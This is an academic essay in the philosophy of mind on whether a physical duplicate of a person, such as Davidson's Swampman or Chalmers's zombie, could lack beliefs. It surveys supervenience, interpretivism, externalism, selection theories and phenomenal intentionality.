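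Davidson could instead appeal to the connection between having beliefs and being interpretable, which would suit him better. Alex Byrne, in *Interpretivism*, formulates the view roughly as follows: it is a priori (knowable without empirical investigation) that someone believes p if and only if an ideal interpreter with the appropriate information would judge that they believe p. The interpreter is an idealised human being, but we can't stipulate that she already knows what people believe or that she never gets it wrong, because that would make the view trivial.

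Interpretivism seems to give us supervenience quite easily:

1. Ruth has a belief if and only if the ideal interpreter would judge that she has it, and the same is true of her duplicate.
2. The interpreter would not judge them differently unless there were a physical difference between them or between their environments.
3. There is no such difference.
4. So the interpreter would make the same judgements about both.
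5. So Ruth and her duplicate have the same beliefs.

Byrne reads both Davidson and Daniel Dennett as interpretivists, but he warns against attributing this argument to either of them. If the argument works, it rules out the mindless duplicate without relying on a psychophysical law. It also doesn't reduce beliefs to anything physical, because the account depends on an interpreter who has beliefs herself.

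The argument can also cover duplicates in other worlds. Discussing a similar account of moral goodness, Byrne suggests treating the ideal observer as an idealisation of human beings as they actually are. Her standards then stay the same when we ask about other possible worlds. If we treat the interpreter this way, we are asking what our interpreter would say about the duplicate, and she has the same evidence about it as about Ruth. It doesn't matter that nobody in the duplicate's world supposedly believes anything, or how people there would interpret one another.

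Davidson thought that several interpretations might fit someone equally well, but any interpretation that fits Ruth also fits her duplicate, so the two are still alike. Suppose that, on one acceptable interpretation, Ruth believes that her neighbour is shy, while on another she believes only that he is unfriendly. The interpreter might seem free to choose the first for Ruth and the second for her duplicate. Byrne answers that the interpreter should instead say of both that it is indeterminate whether they believe he is shy.

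This seems right. An interpreter who tossed a coin between the two interpretations might treat Ruth and her duplicate differently, but the toss wouldn't reveal a difference in what they believe. Indeterminacy would be more worrying if one acceptable interpretation gave the duplicate no beliefs at all. But that interpretation would fit Ruth equally well, so it would also be indeterminate whether Ruth had any beliefs.

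The weaker point is interpretivism itself, which Byrne rejects. One of his objections concerns someone who glimpses a rabbit in tall grass while walking alone. The walker shows no sign of having seen it and has forgotten it by the end of the walk. Still, the walker briefly believed there was a rabbit ahead, and would have reported it if they had met a rabbit hunter. An interpreter who knew only what the walker actually did could easily miss this belief. Even if she knew what was going on in the walker's head, we couldn't know a priori that she could find it. So she has to know what the walker would have done in other circumstances, which she often can't work out from what they actually did. Byrne thinks this makes her too unlike the ordinary interpreters who were supposed to make the view plausible.

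If the interpreter does need to know what people would have done, Byrne's argument for supervenience also depends on the physical laws. Suppose a world has the same particular physical facts as ours but different laws. The walker's counterpart there takes the same walk, but might not have mentioned a rabbit if a hunter had come along. The interpreter could then judge the two walkers differently, even though the same things actually happen to both. As with functionalism, the argument is most secure if the duplicate's world has the same physical laws as ours.

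A much weaker view than full interpretivism would also exclude a duplicate with no beliefs at all. Byrne also considers the view that something has a mind if an ideal interpreter would judge that it has one. This weaker view avoids many problems about particular beliefs. For example, someone who reaches for a cup may secretly think it is an illusion, so an interpreter might be wrong to say that he believes there is a cup there, but he has a mind either way. Byrne says that the weaker view, if true, would make the physical facts metaphysically sufficient for the existence of minds.

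He thinks it would be very hard to find a convincing counterexample to this view, but suspects that it appeals to people for a bad reason. It resembles the old argument that there must be other minds because you are surely a clear example of one. Anyone who takes mindless duplicates seriously will deny that the interpreter's judgement guarantees a mind. So the weaker view shows what follows if minds are always recognisable in this way, but gives a sceptic little reason to think they are.

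Davidson also may not have accepted enough of interpretivism to use it here. Byrne quotes a 1994 reply in which Davidson said he had argued only that natural languages can be radically interpreted, not that every language can be. Byrne takes this to mean that human languages are only contingently interpretable, which he finds hard to reconcile with Davidson's other work. Such a contingent fact wouldn't by itself rule out a mindless duplicate in another possible world.

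### Dualism and chancy laws

Dualists have a simpler way to exclude the duplicate. Roche describes David Chalmers's naturalistic dualism, which posits basic psychophysical laws as well as basic physical ones. If a psychophysical law guarantees that anything with P* has Ruth's beliefs, a mindless duplicate is nomologically impossible. It could still exist in a world with our physical laws but no psychophysical ones.

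The dualist can therefore distinguish between obeying all our laws and obeying only our physical laws. Davidson can't make this distinction for strict laws, because he thought they were all physical. This is the main reason the five-step argument affects him but not the dualist.

However, the dualist's laws rule out mindless duplicates only if they are deterministic. A hypothetical law might give anything that comes to have P* a 0.9 chance of having all of Ruth's beliefs and a 0.1 chance of having none. This could be a strict law in Davidson's sense, since strict laws can be probabilistic. But a mindless duplicate wouldn't break it, because the law implies that one should occur in every ten cases on average.

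Weak supervenience also fails if there is a law like this. Suppose the universe repeats and contains two complete duplicates with P*, whose chances are independent. The probability that both have beliefs is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the probability that neither does is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. That leaves a probability of 0.18 that only one has beliefs. With ten duplicates, the probability that at least one has no beliefs is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65. So there are worlds that obey all the laws and contain people who are physically alike but mentally different.

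The law could instead give the duplicate a separate 0.9 chance of having each belief. If Ruth had only a hundred beliefs and their chances were independent, the probability that her duplicate had none of them would be 0.1¹⁰⁰. This is extremely small, but a world in which the duplicate had none of them would still be nomologically possible.

Chance within physics doesn't make duplicates without beliefs possible. If it is a matter of chance whether an atom in Ruth's brain decays, then by definition the corresponding atom in a complete duplicate of her does the same thing. Chance would allow a duplicate without her belief only if it also affected whether someone in that complete physical state had the belief.

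A law like this would be hard to discover. A duplicate without beliefs would still say "yes" when asked whether there is life on Mars, so we couldn't estimate the 0.9 by asking people. If having the belief affected what Ruth's body did, the two would soon differ physically and would no longer be complete duplicates.

### What each position allows

The table concerns a complete duplicate of Ruth that has no beliefs. It assumes that Ruth has beliefs and that, on the physicalist views, nothing non-physical interferes.

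| Position | Nomologically possible? | Metaphysically possible? |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson with weak supervenience, counting only strict laws | Yes, if metaphysically possible | Yes, unless something besides weak supervenience excludes it |
| Davidson with weak supervenience, counting hedged laws too | Only if hedged laws allow exceptions without interference | Yes, unless something besides weak supervenience excludes it |
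| Supervenience as a metaphysical necessity, whatever the laws | No | No |
| Functionalism, with physical states playing the roles | No | Only under different physical laws |
| Interpretivism | No | Perhaps under different physical laws, but not under ours |
| Dualism with deterministic psychophysical laws | No | Yes |
| Dualism with chancy psychophysical laws | Yes | Yes |

Oddly, a dualist who accepts deterministic laws can rule out the duplicate more firmly than Davidson, who thought that every mental event was physical. But Davidson still differs from a dualist who accepts chancy laws, because weak supervenience excludes a mindless duplicate of Ruth in the actual world and chancy laws allow one.

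## Duplicates with different surroundings or histories

An intrinsic duplicate of Ruth need not share her surroundings or her past, so content externalists think it could have different beliefs. Most of the discussion concerns three imagined cases. In two, the duplicate's beliefs differ from the original's. In the third, Davidson's Swampman, the duplicate has no beliefs at all, which is a much stronger claim.

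### A planet with a different liquid

Putnam (1975), in *The meaning of 'meaning'*, imagined a distant planet, Twin Earth, almost exactly like ours. The liquid in its lakes looks and tastes like water and quenches thirst, but it is a different substance, whose long formula Putnam abbreviated to XYZ. People there speak what sounds like English and call this liquid "water". Putnam set the story in 1750, when nobody on either planet knew enough chemistry to tell the two liquids apart. An Earthling called Oscar and his counterpart on Twin Earth have the same feelings and the same inner monologue, but the lakes around them contain different liquids. Putnam argued that Oscar's word "water" referred to H2O and his counterpart's to XYZ, because each used the word for anything that was the same liquid as the stuff in his own lakes.

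The two men can't be exact intrinsic duplicates, because human bodies contain water. In *Twenty-First Excursus*, Chalmers instead treats them as alike in functional organisation and conscious experience. Another of Putnam's examples avoids the problem. He couldn't tell an elm from a beech, and he imagined a molecule-for-molecule double on a planet where people swap the two words. Putnam means elms when he says "elm", but his double means beeches.

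So far this concerns only what words mean. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a difference in what people mean doesn't by itself entail a difference in what they think, and Putnam called it "absurd" to suppose that his double's psychological state was any different from his own. He meant narrow psychological states, which require nothing to exist except the person who has them.

Davidson extends the point to beliefs. If Oscar looks at a glass and says "Here's a glass of water", and his counterpart says the same about a glass of XYZ, both are sincere and right. Their words mean different things, so it is natural to conclude that they believe different things. Similarly, Ruth's duplicate in a world without Mars might believe that there is life on some other red planet.

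### A community with a different use of a word

*Individualism and the mental* (Burge, 1979) describes a man who has had arthritis in his wrists and ankles for years and knows many ordinary facts about it. He comes to believe that it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him this is impossible, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints.

Burge then asks us to imagine that the man's life had followed the same physical course from birth. He has the same diseases and pains, hears and says the same words at the same times, and has the same dispositions. The only difference is that doctors and dictionaries in his community also apply "arthritis" to other ailments, including the one in his thigh. Burge concludes that the man would have no beliefs about arthritis, since no word he knew would mean arthritis. When he said "I have arthritis in my thigh", he would be expressing a different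 belief, and it would be true.

Unlike in Twin Earth, the man's own physical history, considered apart from the people around him, is the same in both situations. So if Burge is right, the supervenience base must include what other speakers do as well as the person's own bodily history.

Davidson rejected Burge's conclusion. He had once thought that only inflammation due to calcium deposits counted as arthritis. Suppose that he, still under this impression, and his friend Arthur, who knows better, both say "Carl has arthritis". According to Burge, they express the same belief. But someone reporting Davidson's belief to a doctor by telephone would want to add that Davidson thinks arthritis must come from calcium deposits. Davidson thought this showed that the two beliefs were not quite the same, because the content of one belief depends on the content of others. Burge could answer that the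 report without the addition is true but misleading.

It is hard to say who is right, but the answer doesn't much affect whether a duplicate could lack beliefs altogether, because Burge's patient has many beliefs in either community, and so do both Oscars.

### A speaker with no past

In Davidson's story, lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while he is standing nearby. It reduces his body to its elements and, by coincidence, turns the tree into his physical replica. The replica, Swampman, walks out of the swamp, seems to recognise Davidson's friends and appears to return their greetings in English. He moves into Davidson's house and seems to write articles on radical interpretation. Nobody can tell the difference. Swampman has Davidson's physical make-up and the surroundings Davidson would have had, and lacks only a past.

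Davidson thought that Swampman couldn't recognise Davidson's friends, because he had never met them, and couldn't remember the house or know anyone's name. He also thought that Swampman couldn't mean what Davidson means by "house", because he did not learn the word in a context that would give it the right meaning, "or any meaning at all". Davidson didn't see how Swampman could mean anything by the sounds he made, or have any thoughts.

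This reflects Davidson's view of how thoughts come to be about things. If sightings of the moon, and nothing else, cause someone to hold a sentence true, then the sentence probably means something like "There's the moon". People can learn the word "moon" without ever seeing the moon, but Davidson held that all thought and language must have a foundation in direct causal connections of this kind, and that the connections are historical. Without them, an interpreter could never find out what anyone thought. He added that his argument for this needed no science fiction, so he seems to have meant Swampman to illustrate the view rather than to support it.

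Davidson compared beliefs with sunburn. Two people's skin could be in exactly the same condition, but only the person whose condition was caused by the sun would be sunburned. The sunburn is still a condition of the skin, though it counts as sunburn only because the sun caused it. Davidson thought that beliefs, too, are states of the body that we identify partly by their causes. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Foundations of Mind*, a review of Burge's essays, makes a related point against Putnam's slogan that meanings "just ain't in the head". It argues that the twins' thoughts are in their heads and are different thoughts, though we classify them partly by what is outside.

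Davidson denied that beliefs supervene on the state of the brain, but he could still hold that they supervene on the physical, since he and Swampman have different causal histories.

Swampman also breaks no law of physics. Ludwig (1996), in *Duplicating Thoughts*, discusses an accidental replica of himself and allows that its appearance is perhaps not quite physically impossible, though so unlikely that the universe might end first. So if Davidson is right about Swampman, an intrinsic duplicate without beliefs is nomologically possible. Unlike the argument about complete duplicates, this one doesn't depend on Davidson's view that there are no strict psychophysical laws. Even a dualist who accepts deterministic psychophysical laws could agree, provided those laws connect beliefs with bodies and their histories rather than with bodies alone.

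### Whether a fluent speaker could lack beliefs

Many people find it hard to take seriously Davidson's verdict that Swampman has no thoughts. Swampman could get through a long dinner party without anyone noticing anything odd, and if someone told him he had no beliefs, he would probably argue well that he did. If he stepped back from the kerb, we would say he thought a bus was coming.

Davidson might reply that we hear Swampman's sounds as English words only because we assume that he learned English. But an interpreter who knows how he came into existence and assumes nothing about his language can still watch what prompts him to speak. On the first clear night, she will find that the moon prompts him to say "There's the moon" and that street lamps don't. Davidson thought that interpreters rely on this kind of evidence, and there is as much of it for Swampman as there would have been for Davidson.

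Davidson says, roughly, that the dispositions must have come from earlier contact with the moon, but it isn't clear why their origin should matter if the interpreter can interpret the speaker without knowing it. The claim that thoughts must be about something in the world seems to require only that the speaker now responds to things in the right way.

Ludwig disputes the inference from what Swampman can't remember to what he can't mean. He accepts the claims about recognising, remembering and knowing, because these states require the right past. But people can mean house by "house" without remembering where their house is, or nobody could sincerely ask where he lived. Ludwig also argues that if learning a word requires explicitly recognising what it means, we probably learned very few of our own words. If it requires only some causal process that left us disposed to use the word as we do,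 Swampman has been through one too. This seems a good reply to the remark about "house", but it doesn't quite answer the argument about the moon, because Davidson required a causal process that involved the moon.

Ludwig also asks what it would be like to be such a replica. If he had come into existence just after someone else finished the first sentence of his paper, he would be wrong about having a wife, colleagues and a deadline, and nobody would have invited him to write anything. Yet he seems able to work out which of his thoughts he would still have. He may only be imagining himself in the replica's place, but he thinks we would notice any obvious incoherence in the story.

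That may be so, but the incoherence need not be obvious. Someone who knows no chemistry can imagine water that contains no hydrogen and notice nothing wrong. Ludwig's story does give Davidson more reason to offer an argument, and Ludwig is right that our intuitions alone don't show that Swampman has no thoughts.

Ludwig separates four questions that are easy to run together. He answers them for his own replica:

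- Would it have the same thoughts as Ludwig? Not all of them, on any theory. When Ludwig thinks "I am tired", he thinks about Ludwig, and the replica thinks about itself.
- Would it speak his language? Not exactly. Ludwig fixes whom some names refer to by descriptions such as "the man I met last Friday in my office", and the replica didn't meet anyone last Friday.
- Would it have any thoughts? Philosophy can't tell us.
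- Would it speak any language? Philosophy can't tell us that either.

He regards the last two as empirical questions, but it is hard to see what the evidence would be. The replica will say and do what Ludwig would have said and done, whether or not it has thoughts. Perhaps Ludwig is best understood as claiming that it is contingent whether physical duplication brings thoughts with it, which could be true even if nobody could find out.

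The table applies his classification of theories to an accidental intrinsic duplicate of Ruth. It leaves aside beliefs that the duplicate would express with the word "I".

| What fixes the content of beliefs | Does the duplicate share Ruth's beliefs? | Does it have any beliefs? |
|---|---|---|
| Past causal relations to things | No | No |
| How others in the community use words | Not if it is in a different community or in none | Yes |
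| Present dispositions and present surroundings | Many of them, if it takes her place | Presumably |
| Internal physical make-up | Yes | Yes |
| Something internal that physical make-up does not fix | Not settled | Not settled |

Only the theory in the first row implies that the duplicate has no beliefs, and it does so only if every belief depends on past relations. If Ruth's belief about Mars depends on her past but her belief that two and two make four does not, a duplicate with no past could still have the arithmetical belief.

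### Theories based on natural selection

R. G. Millikan and David Papineau agree with Davidson that Swampman has no beliefs, but for a different reason. They hold that the content of a belief depends on biological function, that is, on what the mechanisms that produce and use the belief were selected to do. Hearts, for example, have the function of pumping blood because pumping blood helped our ancestors to survive and have descendants with hearts. A belief can have the function of matching the facts and still fail to match them, just as a heart can fail to pump blood. The approach therefore explains false belief, which is difficult to explain with simpler causal theories.

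Swampman has no ancestors, so on a selection theory the organ that pumps blood in his chest doesn't have that function, and the states in his brain have no content. Davidson's argument relied instead on Swampman's own lack of contact with the world.

Papineau replies to people who find this absurd that he is offering a hypothesis about what beliefs are, like the hypothesis that water is H2O, and not analysing the everyday concept of belief. We can imagine a liquid that is just like water but contains no hydrogen, and this doesn't refute chemistry. Likewise, he thinks our ability to imagine a believer without a history doesn't refute the selection theory.

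This seems right about what imagination can show, but it helps Papineau's critics as much as it helps him. A functionalist can also claim to have discovered that what makes a state a belief is its present causal role. We accept the chemical hypothesis because it explains how samples of water behave. Selection history explains why people have the kinds of inner states they do, but it is less obvious that we need it to explain why someone steps back from a bus. Swampman's step back has the same immediate causes in his brain as Davidson's would have had.

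Millikan emphasises what makes something a member of a kind. Human beings resemble one another because they descend from common ancestors, and this is why we can learn about one person by studying another. Swampman resembles them by accident, so what we know about people gives us no reason to expect anything in particular of him. One could object that he is physically just like Davidson and subject to the same laws of physics, so we can expect him to do what Davidson would have done. Millikan can accept this prediction and say that it comes from physics, not from knowing what kind of creature he is. The two sides then disagree about whether "believer" is a kind that requires common ancestry, and the Swampman example can't settle this disagreement.

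### When Swampman would begin to believe things

Davidson didn't deny that an accidental or artificial creature could think. In a note to the story, he said that Swampman "simply needs time" to acquire a suitable causal history, though it is hard to say how much.

Swampman will never remember Davidson's childhood, but he would seem to acquire some thoughts quickly. Once he has met one of Davidson's friends on the road, he can recognise her the next day. After a night outdoors, the moon has caused him to say "There's the moon" several times. Beliefs about Vienna might take longer, but he could learn the name from other people, as most of us did.

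However, Davidson also held that thoughts are not "independent atoms". Nobody could have a belief about the moon and no beliefs about anything else, so Swampman couldn't acquire his beliefs one at a time. Davidson can answer that Swampman need not have a first belief. Children also go from having no beliefs to having many, and nobody can identify the day it happens.

But a child's habits of speech change as it learns. It comes to say "moon" because people said the word while pointing at the moon. Swampman says "moon" at the right moments before he has ever seen the moon, and he uses the word the same way afterwards. If contact with the moon is enough to give his word a meaning, he gains his first beliefs without any noticeable change in how he speaks or reasons. If the contact must also explain how he came to use the word as he does, the words he started with may never acquire meanings, because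 the explanation will always be the lightning that created him.

A compromise would be to require that contact help maintain the habit. If the moon began to look quite different, Swampman would adjust what he says, so after a while his use of the word depends partly on the real moon. This might take days or perhaps only hours. The history Davidson requires would then be real but very short, and it would be odd for so much to depend on it.

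Selection theories differ on whether Swampman could ever acquire beliefs. If learning counts as a kind of selection, because people keep the habits that work, he could acquire them during his lifetime. If only evolution counts, he could teach philosophy for decades and die without ever having believed anything, though his distant descendants might have beliefs. It seems much harder to accept that he would never have beliefs than that he has none on his first morning.

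There is still good reason to think that history somehow matters to belief. Davidson imagined being moved to Twin Earth without his knowledge. He would look at a glass of XYZ and wrongly believe that it was water. His present surroundings contain only XYZ, so his past must make this a belief about water. This shows that the past can determine which of two liquids a belief is about, but not that something without a past has no beliefs. Swampman, who has never met either liquid, might have beliefs about whatever he is now responding to.

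### What duplicates have in common

If Ruth and an intrinsic duplicate can differ in what they believe, one might wonder whether beliefs help explain what people do. Both reach for an umbrella when it rains, and the causes inside them are the same. In *Autonomous Psychology and the Belief-Desire Thesis*, Stich examines a principle he calls psychological autonomy. Under this principle, psychological explanations should use only properties that people share with all their replicas, namely those that supervene on a person's current, internal physical state.

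Stich argues that this principle excludes a great many beliefs from psychology. He believes that he has tasted a Château d'Yquem 1962, and so does a replica that someone has just made of him. Stich's belief is true, but the replica's is false because the replica has never tasted any wine. In another example, Stich is frozen, stored in Iceland for a century or two and then thawed out in exactly the same physical state. He still believes that it is the twentieth century and that there are strawberry farms nearby, but these beliefs are now false. Since he assumes that beliefs with different truth values are different beliefs, he concludes that the beliefs in each example differ even though the internal physical state is the same.

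Stich allows that replicas have beliefs, and his wine example depends on the new replica having a false one. Davidson says Swampman can't have a false belief, so a philosopher who uses both examples to support externalism has to give up one of them.

The assumption about truth values is also less secure than it looks, as Stich admits in an appendix. If Jones and Smith each think "I will win the next presidential election", we can say just as naturally that they believe the same thing as that they believe different things. Stich therefore bases the assumption on a theory that belief is a relation to something abstract, such as a proposition, that represents the world as being a certain way. Anyone who instead says that Jones and Smith believe the same thing can also say that Ruth and her duplicate share a belief when each thinks "I am cold".

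One response to Stich is that duplicates share narrow content, which depends only on what is inside them. On this view, a belief about water combines narrow content with a relation to the local liquid. Jerry Fodor, for example, suggested treating narrow content as a rule that gives different results in different surroundings. Oscar and his counterpart have the same rule in their heads, and it yields a belief about H2O on Earth and a belief about XYZ on Twin Earth.

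Stich doubts that what the duplicates share is a belief, because by itself it refers to nothing and is neither true nor false. This seems a fair objection to Fodor's version, since a rule isn't about anything in the world until it is combined with surroundings.

Some beliefs may still be narrow. Chalmers points out that Putnam's argument works for names and for words like "water", but doesn't obviously extend to "zero", "and", "friend" or "conscious". Burge's argument might extend to them, but only for speakers who defer to others about what the words mean. Ludwig thinks that many thoughts, which he calls "Cartesian thoughts", would survive the loss of our histories and surroundings, and that these are the ones we rely on when we decide what to do. If such thoughts exist, the usual arguments for externalism give no reason to deny them to Swampman.

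Even narrow content can't depend only on the physical state of a person's body at a moment. Chalmers discusses an example from Justin Fisher about creatures called pulselings, whose planet receives a burst of cosmic rays every hundredth of a second. Their brains work normally only because of the bursts, while another species has brains that work normally only without them. A member of each species could have exactly the same brain state for an instant while one was driving and the other was playing the saxophone. It is hard to believe they would be thinking the same things.

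Chalmers accepts the example and concludes that duplicates must also share their local dispositions, which determine how one inner state leads to the next. An intrinsic duplicate of Ruth might therefore lack her causal organisation in a very strange environment, even under the same physical laws. Swampman avoids this complication because he appears where Davidson was standing.

### Whether experience could differ too

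Externalists can agree that Swampman has vivid images of Davidson's old house, and deny only that he remembers it. Most philosophers think that experiences such as these images do depend only on what is going on inside a person, at least under the actual laws of nature. Vasilyev, Olson and colleagues (2021), in *Discussion. Local Natural Supervenience and Causation*, debate an argument by Vadim Vasilyev that they don't. It goes roughly like this:

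1. Under the actual laws, two people could reach exactly the same brain state by different routes.
2. Different pasts tend to produce different memories, including different images of past events.
3. So two people in exactly the same brain state could have different images of past events.

Eric Olson replies that two situations can each be possible without being possible together. It may rain in Moscow tomorrow, and it may stay dry, but it can't do both. Daniel Stoljar makes a similar objection. Two objects of exactly the same shade can differ in shape, and two objects that differ in shape can differ in colour, but two objects of exactly the same shade can't differ in colour.

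Keith Frankish imagines a camera that stores pictures of someone's past on a drive. Two drives could reach the same physical state by different routes, and although different pasts tend to leave different pictures, two drives in the same state must hold the same pictures. Vasilyev answers that his argument isn't meant for purely physical systems, and that we have no reason to think people in the same brain state couldn't have different memories.

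That doesn't seem enough. Different pasts normally give people different memories by leaving different traces in their brains, but in the case Vasilyev needs, the traces are the same. His second premise is plausible for ordinary people, but that gives us little reason to accept it for duplicates. Even if he were right, he could accept global supervenience, since he suggests that physical differences elsewhere in the world might explain why the two people's experiences differ.

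## Zombies and whether belief requires consciousness

Ruth's zombie would be a complete duplicate of her, except that it would have no conscious experience. If you stepped on its foot, it would shout but feel nothing. It shares her past, so Davidson's reason for denying beliefs to Swampman doesn't apply to it.

Philosophers have mostly used zombies to argue about consciousness and have spent much less time on whether a zombie would believe what it said. For a zombie to be a physical duplicate without beliefs, zombies must be possible and belief must require consciousness.

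### From conceivability to possibility

The best-known version of the zombie argument comes from Chalmers (1996), in *The Conscious Mind*. With the steps spelled out, it goes like this:

1. We can coherently conceive of a world that is physically identical to ours, with the same physical laws, but in which nobody is conscious.
2. If we can coherently conceive of such a world, it is metaphysically possible.
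3. So such a world is metaphysically possible.
4. People in our world are conscious.
5. So two metaphysically possible worlds can be physically identical and differ in consciousness.
6. So consciousness does not supervene on the physical with metaphysical necessity.

If this is right, the physical facts don't entail all the others, and any version of physicalism that requires them to is false. Chalmers borrows an image from Saul Kripke, in which God still had work to do after fixing the physical facts.

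A zombie is conceivable if its description reveals no contradiction, however carefully we think about it. Picturing one isn't enough, since it would look just like the conscious person it duplicates. Chalmers compares the zombie to a mile-high unicycle. Nobody can prove that the unicycle's description is coherent, but he thinks that anyone who calls it incoherent should say where the contradiction lies. He also suggests starting with a copy of someone that has silicon chips instead of neurons. Most people find it coherent to suppose that such a copy has no experiences, and he argues that replacing the chips with neurons could not introduce a contradiction.

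Some physicalists reject step 1. We can think we have conceived of something when we have only misdescribed what we imagined. In Chalmers's own example, someone tries to imagine that Fermat's last theorem is false by imagining that mathematicians announce a counterexample. Since the theorem is true, that person has only imagined mathematicians making a mistake. Perhaps we likewise imagine a body that works exactly as Ruth's does, add that it feels nothing, and fail to notice the contradiction.

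The idea of a zombie would be contradictory if being conscious just meant having certain abilities, such as being able to report one's inner states. Chalmers replies that this changes the subject, because we could explain how Ruth reports her pain and still wonder why it hurts. He seems right about that proposal. But our failure to find a contradiction is little evidence that there is none, since mathematicians looked for more than three centuries before they proved Fermat's theorem and so showed that denying it leads to a contradiction.

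Other physicalists accept step 1 and reject step 2. They think consciousness could be necessarily connected to brain processes, as water is to H2O, even if nobody could discover this by thinking about the concepts.

Chalmers answers that someone who imagines water without hydrogen is imagining a possible world whose lakes contain something like Putnam's XYZ, and is wrong only to call that liquid "water". It is hard to see what the corresponding mistake about zombies would be, because anything that feels like a pain is a pain. So the physicalist needs a different kind of necessary connection from the one between water and H2O.

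Physicalists can at least explain why the connection between physical and conscious states would be so hard to see. We might have two unrelated ways of thinking about a single state, one from neuroscience and one from being in it. We couldn't work out from either that they were about the same state, so zombies would seem possible whether or not they were. This doesn't show that zombies are impossible, but it makes our ability to conceive of them weaker evidence that they are possible.

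Chalmers's view also has an awkward consequence, which he calls the paradox of phenomenal judgment. His zombie twin writes a long book on the mysteries of consciousness and argues with zombie materialists, who are right about their world. What the twin types has a purely physical explanation, and the same explanation applies to Chalmers. So it seems we can explain why Chalmers says he is conscious without mentioning his consciousness. He regards this as the greatest tension in views like his. He replies that we know about our experiences by being directly acquainted with them, not because they cause our beliefs about them. Someone who finds this hard to accept has a reason to doubt that zombies are possible, even without knowing whether step 1 or step 2 is wrong.

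Professional philosophers disagree about both steps. The 2020 PhilPapers Survey asked: "Zombies: inconceivable, conceivable but not metaphysically possible, or metaphysically possible?" PhilPapers' *Survey Results* give these figures for the 1,610 people who answered:

| Answer | Accept or lean towards |
|---|---|
| Inconceivable | 16.40% |
| Conceivable but not metaphysically possible | 36.52% |
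| Metaphysically possible | 24.41% |
| Other | 24.16% |

The figures add up to slightly more than 100% because respondents could endorse more than one answer. More than twice as many said that zombies are conceivable but not possible as said that they are inconceivable.

### What a zombie has in common with Ruth

If zombies are possible, whether they have beliefs depends on what kind of state a belief is. Chalmers distinguishes two concepts of mind. A state is phenomenal if there is something it feels like to be in it, and psychological if it plays the right causal role in producing behaviour. Many everyday words cover both. "Pain" can mean the unpleasant feeling or the state that injuries cause and that makes people pull away. "Learning" is almost purely psychological, since something learns if it adapts its behaviour in the right way, whatever this feels like.

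A zombie shares all the psychological states of the person it duplicates. Ruth's zombie lives in a world with the same physical laws as ours, so its inner states have the same causes and effects as hers. In the psychological sense, it sees the trees outside the window and tastes the chocolate it is eating.

Philosophers most often treat belief as psychological too, as functionalists do. On this view, Ruth's zombie would believe there is life on Mars. Chalmers has some sympathy with this view. He believes that Don Bradman was the greatest cricketer of all time, and he thinks he could have had the same belief with a very different accompanying experience. The experience is faint, and it is hard to see how it could make the belief a belief about Bradman.

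However, he doesn't claim to have shown that a zombie truly believes anything. He allows that a being with no inner life might have only "pseudobeliefs", which explain most of what beliefs explain. So he distinguishes a deflationary concept of belief, which requires only the causal role, from an inflationary one, which also requires consciousness. He isn't much concerned with which concept is the "true" one, because his subject is consciousness. But the choice is very important to whether a complete duplicate of Ruth could lack beliefs, because a zombie has beliefs on the deflationary concept but not on the inflationary one.

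### Beliefs about one's own experience

Chalmers makes an exception for some beliefs about experience, which he thinks depend on more than causal roles. He uses Frank Jackson's example of Mary, a scientist who knows all the physical facts about colour vision but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. When she first sees something red, she learns that red things cause experiences like *this*. A physical duplicate of Mary who had green experiences whenever Mary had red ones would use the same words but learn something different. Chalmers concludes that the content of Mary's belief depends partly on the experience itself.

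A zombie has no experience that could play this part. When Ruth has a headache and thinks that it feels like this, her zombie is in a state with the same causal role, which leads it to say the same things. Chalmers calls such a state a judgment and leaves open how much content it shares with Ruth's belief.

The zombie will also say "I am conscious". This would be true if it meant only that the zombie is awake and can report its inner states, but Chalmers points out that his own zombie twin would insist that he meant something more. It seems reasonable to take the twin's word about what he means and conclude that his claim is false.

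It is less clear that the zombie's word "conscious" means exactly what ours does. Suppose some being had a non-physical property that wasn't experience but was related to its brain much as experience is related to ours. If Ruth said that this being was conscious, she would be wrong. It is hard to say whether her zombie would be wrong too, since it has never been acquainted with experience and so may be unable to distinguish experience from this other property. Chalmers leaves the question open.

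If Chalmers is right about Mary, and she and her duplicate are both possible, complete physical duplicates can differ in belief. Beliefs would then not supervene on the physical with metaphysical necessity, even if a zombie had all of Ruth's beliefs about Mars, umbrellas and arithmetic. But this difference between duplicates is much smaller than if one of them had no beliefs at all.

### Searle's connection principle

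In *Consciousness, explanatory inversion, and cognitive science*, John Searle (1990) holds that an unconscious belief, like any unconscious state that is really about something, must be accessible to consciousness in principle. He calls this the connection principle.

Searle's main reason is that thoughts represent things under particular aspects. Ruth might believe that the evening star is bright without believing that the morning star is, although both are Venus. Searle holds that these aspects are essential to a mental state, and that we can understand a state as really being about something only in terms of its accessibility to consciousness. An unconscious belief can therefore represent Venus as the evening star only because it could become a conscious thought that does so. A zombie's states could never become conscious, so they would only resemble beliefs.

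But Ruth's zombie also treats the two descriptions differently. It agrees that the evening star is bright, hesitates to say the same of the morning star, and would be surprised to learn that they are the same planet. Searle has to say that none of this gives its states an aspect. Perhaps the zombie's behaviour and inner organisation leave several interpretations open, as Davidson thought a speaker's behaviour might. But a state with partly indeterminate content seems different from a state with no content.

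Fodor and Lepore, in *What Is The Connection Principle?*, complain that Searle's only argument is that he can't think of anything except potential consciousness that would distinguish real intentionality from the fake kind. They add that this hasn't impressed most cognitive scientists, whose theories of vision and language have succeeded despite positing states that nobody could become conscious of. Block, in *Consciousness and accessibility*, doubts that many of them care whether such states count as "mental". This is a fair point about the rules of grammar in someone's head, but it helps less with Ruth's zombie, since the question there is whether its states are beliefs.

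### Content that comes from experience

In 2002, Terence Horgan and John Tienson argued for what they called phenomenal intentionality, which is intentionality that someone has purely because of what their experience is like. On this view, two people with exactly the same experiences share a good deal of what they think, even if one is a brain in a vat. One reason for the view is that understanding a sentence seems to have its own feel. "Visiting relatives can be boring" can be about going to see relatives or about relatives who come to stay, and many people notice a difference when they switch between the readings, although the words sound the same.

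Even if experience is enough to give a thought its content, something else might be enough too. To conclude that a zombie has no thoughts, we need the stronger claim that all content comes from experience, directly or indirectly. Some later defenders of phenomenal intentionality accept something like this, but they then need to explain how unconscious states get their contents. Uriah Kriegel has suggested that an unconscious state has the content that an ideal interpreter would ascribe to it, where the interpreter's own thoughts get their contents from experience. But the interpreter could interpret a zombie's states just as easily, so it is not obvious why those states wouldn't have content too.

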